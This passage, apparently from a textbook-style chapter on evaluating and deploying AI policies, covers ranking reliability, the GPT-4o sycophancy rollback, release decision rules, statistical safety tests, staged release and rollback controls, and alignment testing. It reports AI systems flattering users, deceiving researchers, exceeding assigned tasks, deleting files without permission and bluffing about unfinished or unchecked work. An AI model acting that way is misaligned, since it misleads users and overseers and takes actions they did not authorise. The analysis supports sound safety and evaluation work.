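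A low correlation can also come from noise in the two rankings. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the rankings, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself on tasks of the same kind. If both are 0.7, the observed correlation will be only about 0.7 even when the true order is identical. In the planning competition, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many of them were tied. A developer should measure reliability first, for example by comparing the rankings from two random halves of the old tasks.

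Scores can also fall when the task changes, whether or not the ranking changes. Patel and colleagues cite an agent benchmark where success dropped from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and another test where vaguer requests lowered it from 80.6% to 48.6%. If every agent's score fell by the same amount, the ranking would still be right, but the best agent might no longer be good enough to use.

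They also suggest scoring each agent by its weighted average performance, minus penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across tasks. They haven't chosen the weights. The score rewards steadiness, which isn't the same as predictive validity, since an agent that is equally mediocre everywhere has a perfectly stable rank. Steadiness may be worth some loss of average performance in maintenance work, but that is a decision about the objective.

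The competition ranked agents by benchmark scores, not by human preference. The same tests work with votes if the developer collects comparisons on one set of tasks and checks the order on another. But if judges reward long answers on both sets, a ranking could pass all three tests and still place the wrong policy higher every time. The developer therefore also has to measure outcomes on the new tasks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no outcome data from working installations, such as how often operators overrule an agent or whether it reduces the number of incidents.

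## Deciding whether to deploy the top-ranked policy

A policy can rank first by human preference, pass its tests and still be a mistake to release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version. The company began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

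### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to deploy an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Only the checks on the finished model could have caught this combined effect, because the other tests covered each change separately.

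| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed test sets | Lost skill in mathematics, coding or chat | Any behaviour the test sets didn't cover |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Harm to ordinary users from too much agreement |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Odd behaviour that nobody had thought to measure | How often it happened and how much harm it did |
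| A/B test, giving a few users the new version | Whether users liked the answers at the time | Whether the answers were good for them |

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to decide whether the testers' unease justified holding the model back despite its good results. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

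The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that AI researchers are trained to trust what they can measure, so a vague worry is unlikely to outweigh perhaps hundreds of favourable signals. Lambert also notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down. A developer who blocked every release that made a tester uneasy might never release anything.

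But a developer can follow up on the unease with a measurement. Suppose the testers write 300 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan. If the old version goes along with 10% of the plans and the new one with 25%, the difference is about five standard errors, so a few hundred prompts would have been enough to detect a change of that size if the developer had tested for it.

The judges could also have been people who didn't write the prompts. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. In an A/B test of approval, users always judge answers to their own prompts. Someone who has just proposed a plan enjoys hearing that it is brilliant, while a stranger reading the same exchange has no stake in it.

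After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before launch.

### Four decision rules

Suppose a developer has three candidate policies and three plausible versions of the true objective. The first is approval, the percentage of answers that users like. The second is accuracy, the percentage of factual questions the policy answers correctly. The third is candour, the percentage of bad plans in which the policy points out the problem.

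| Policy | Approval | Accuracy | Candour | Weighted sum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 50 | 73 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 70 | 67 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 20 |

A developer who picks the policy with the highest preference score ships A. The weighted sum, which gives approval 60% of the weight and each of the other two measures 20%, also favours A. With equal weights, C would win 73 to 68. A weighted sum lets a policy make up for any fault with enough approval. With the 60% weight on approval, a policy with 90% approval and A's accuracy would beat C even if it never pointed out a bad plan.

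Minimum standards prevent that trade. If the developer requires at least 50% for accuracy and 60% for candour, A is excluded and B ranks first because users prefer it to C. The result depends on the minimums, since raising the accuracy minimum to 60% would exclude B too. A minimum for harmlessness could also have excluded the clinical study's most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness more often than the runner-up.

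The last rule picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which limits the damage from being wrong about the objective. A policy's regret on an objective is how far it scores below the best candidate. The largest regret is 30 points for A (on candour), 25 for B (on accuracy) and 20 for C (on approval), so the rule picks C.

This rule needs no weights, but it assumes that a point of candour matters as much as a point of approval. If candour matters half as much, A's largest regret drops to 15, and A wins. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the developer adds a policy D with 95% approval, 60% accuracy and 10% candour. The developer would not deploy D, but adding it raises C's regret on approval to 35 points, and the choice changes from C to B.

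OpenAI's process in April 2025 resembled the third rule, since safety evaluations could block a launch and OpenAI then based its decision on user approval. The rule failed because the list of standards didn't include sycophancy. Minimum standards are still the best of the four rules for severe harms, because a policy that fails one is rejected however popular it is. Among the candidates that pass, a developer can use approval for matters of taste and worst-case regret when the objective is in real doubt. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to find weights or limits that favour a particular candidate.

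### Testing the chosen policy for harm

The scores in the table are estimates, and a policy can meet a minimum standard by luck. A high-confidence safety test allows for this in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts at random.
2. Choose a candidate using only the first part.
3. Measure the candidate's harm on the second part and calculate an upper bound on its true harm.
4. Release it only if the upper bound is below a limit set in advance.

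The split is necessary for the same reason that a winner needs fresh votes.

In the simplest version, the developer counts failures. If a policy fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so seeing no failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

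| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A developer who requires a bound of 1% will therefore reject many acceptable policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail the test 78% of the time, since a single failure raises the bound to about 1.6%. Running more trials reduces these false rejections and is also the only way to support a stricter limit. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

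Even a 1% failure rate can mean many failures when a policy is widely used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation of the kind tested per week, a 1% failure rate would mean five million failures a week.

The trials have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of ten prompts don't count as 300 trials. The developer also can't keep reusing the test. If 20 checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure is about 63%. Retraining a rejected policy and testing it again on the same prompts causes a similar problem.

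### A training method with a safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built such a test into RLHF. They used data in which people had compared answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores, on the harm comparisons.

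Reinforcement learning then searches for the most helpful policy whose average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, stays below a limit. The margin is deliberately large, because checking the cost again and again during training makes a candidate look safer than it is. Finally, the candidate answers m held-out prompts, and the method calculates

U = average cost + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. For 90% confidence, t is about 1.3. If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

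Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4 and the limit is 0. With 100 prompts, U is −0.5 + 1.29 × 4/10 = 0.016, so the candidate narrowly fails. With 400 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, U is −0.24 and it passes. A developer with little data is therefore more likely to deploy no new model than to deploy an unsafe one.

Chittepu and colleagues proved that, if the average cost of the test answers follows a normal distribution, the method returns an unsafe policy no more often than the user allows. They checked this with a small language model, allowing a 10% risk, and found no failures in 30 runs. By the calculation above, zero failures in 30 gives an upper bound of about 9.5%, just under the 10% limit. The runs also resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never tested whether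 it would stop an unsafe one.

In a second experiment, they compared the method at five cost limits with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no final test. In a single run at each limit, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest. The extra caution didn't seem to make the answers less helpful. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts, the new method beat Safe RLHF 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

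The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so a policy can meet the limit even if it occasionally gives a disastrous answer. If 99 answers score −1 each and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of 0. The limit is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF added training terms that pushed the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and trained only on comparisons. As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning until someone checks it against answers that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

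They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. This may not hold if people rephrase harmful requests to get around a refusal. For severe harms, a developer should count failures that people have confirmed and use the learned cost as a supplement.

### What an A/B test of approval leaves out

An A/B test assigns users to the two versions at random, so it reliably shows which version gets more approval. In the GPT-4o case, the problem was the choice of outcome to measure. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

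Suppose 80% of users approve of version A's advice immediately, but only 50% still think it was good a month later. For version B, the figures are 70% and 65%. A would rank first in a test that ends after a week. Approval ratings also leave out users who never rate the advice and people outside the conversation who are affected by the user's decision, such as a partner whom the model urged the user to leave.

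People may come back to a model because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, so usage isn't a safe substitute for measuring whether it helps. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of sycophancy.

An average can also hide differences between uses. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn version was a far better assistant for most tasks and failed only in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI said that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. If such conversations make up 5% of the total, and approval falls by 20 points there but rises by 2 points everywhere else, average approval still rises by 0.9 points.

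A better test would keep a random group of users on the old version for several months, then ask both groups whether past advice had turned out well. But GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, so each version lasted less than three months on average, and the results of a six-month test would apply to a model no longer in use. A developer can still use such a test to learn which short-term signals predict the later answers, and give those signals more weight when judging the next version.

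### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives the policy to progressively larger groups, such as employees, volunteers, 1% of users and then everyone, and decides at each stage whether to continue. The early stages limit how many people a failure can reach, and they provide far more trials than a test before release can. If a policy fails once in 10,000 conversations, 300 test conversations have a 3% chance of including a failure, while 30,000 conversations with early users have a 95% chance.

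Even when a policy is released in stages, someone has to recognise the failure. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users in an A/B test. It then moved to full release within two days, because the signals it was watching during the test were ones that sycophancy improves.

The choice of early users matters too. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. Approving customers can keep a model away from people likely to misuse it. But approved customers are not a random sample of the public, so good results with them are weak evidence of how the model will behave once anyone can use it.

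A rollback trigger is a rule, fixed before release, for when to withdraw the policy. Suppose the old version endorses a harmful plan in 2% of relevant conversations, and reviewers check 1,000 such conversations with the new version each day. The developer could set the trigger at a daily rate of 4%. A new version no worse than the old one would almost never reach that rate by chance, while one with a true rate of 5% would reach it on about 93% of days. A trigger much closer to 2% would cause false alarms, especially with daily checks, unless the developer used a sequential test.

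The trigger also needs someone with the authority to act on it and an old version that is ready to run. In 2025, OpenAI took two days to recognise the problem and another day to restore the old model fully. It has since set up much faster controls for models in development, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These models are trained without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a public service that abruptly would harm the people who rely on it, so the equivalent for a released model is a quick switch to the previous version.

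Rolling back a policy can't restore a deleted file or undo a decision that a user made on bad advice. Safety testing therefore has to catch irreversible harms before release, even if that requires a much larger test.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI held back a more capable model because of its behaviour. It confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported the same day that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

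*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on those tests. The model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks without human help. The faults are more serious in a model that works alone, because it has more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

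The decision to deploy follows the rule of minimum standards, which here include a standard for behaviour. To judge how demanding that standard was, an outsider needs to know both the failure-rate limit and the model's measured failure rate.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, produced roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Halving the rate is an improvement, but if users give the new agent twice as many tasks, the number of incidents stays the same. The improvement also didn't carry over to the next version, so a developer has to test again with each release.

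An agent with access to tools can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. On the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Under this approach, deployment starts when employees begin using the model, and the alignment tests have to come before that.

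### Arena's alignment index

Preference rankings are a poor guide to unauthorised actions and false claims of success, because users often don't notice them. Arena's leaderboard for agents, which randomly assigns models to people's real tasks, is an example. According to Arena's account of the method, the first version averaged five signals. Three depended on users' reactions: whether they marked a task as successful, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether they accepted its corrections. The other two measured how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

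Arena also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing. Suppose one agent finishes 85 of 100 tasks and admits it didn't finish the other 15, so users approve 85. Another agent finishes 80 and bluffs about the other 20. If users notice half of the bluffs, they approve 90, and the less capable and less honest agent ranks first.

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations were better aligned than older ones. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol shares a version number with the model that OpenAI had shelved ten days earlier, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about related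 models.

The index covers real work, which gives it an advantage over tests that developers invent. But its 90,000 sessions average only about 3,300 per model, too few to rank models on rare failures. Two models that delete files without permission in 0.1% and 0.2% of sessions would do so about three and seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. A high rank also doesn't mean a model is safe enough for a particular job. A company whose files have no backup needs an upper bound on the rate of unauthorised deletions in its own kind of work, and may have to reject every model on the list.
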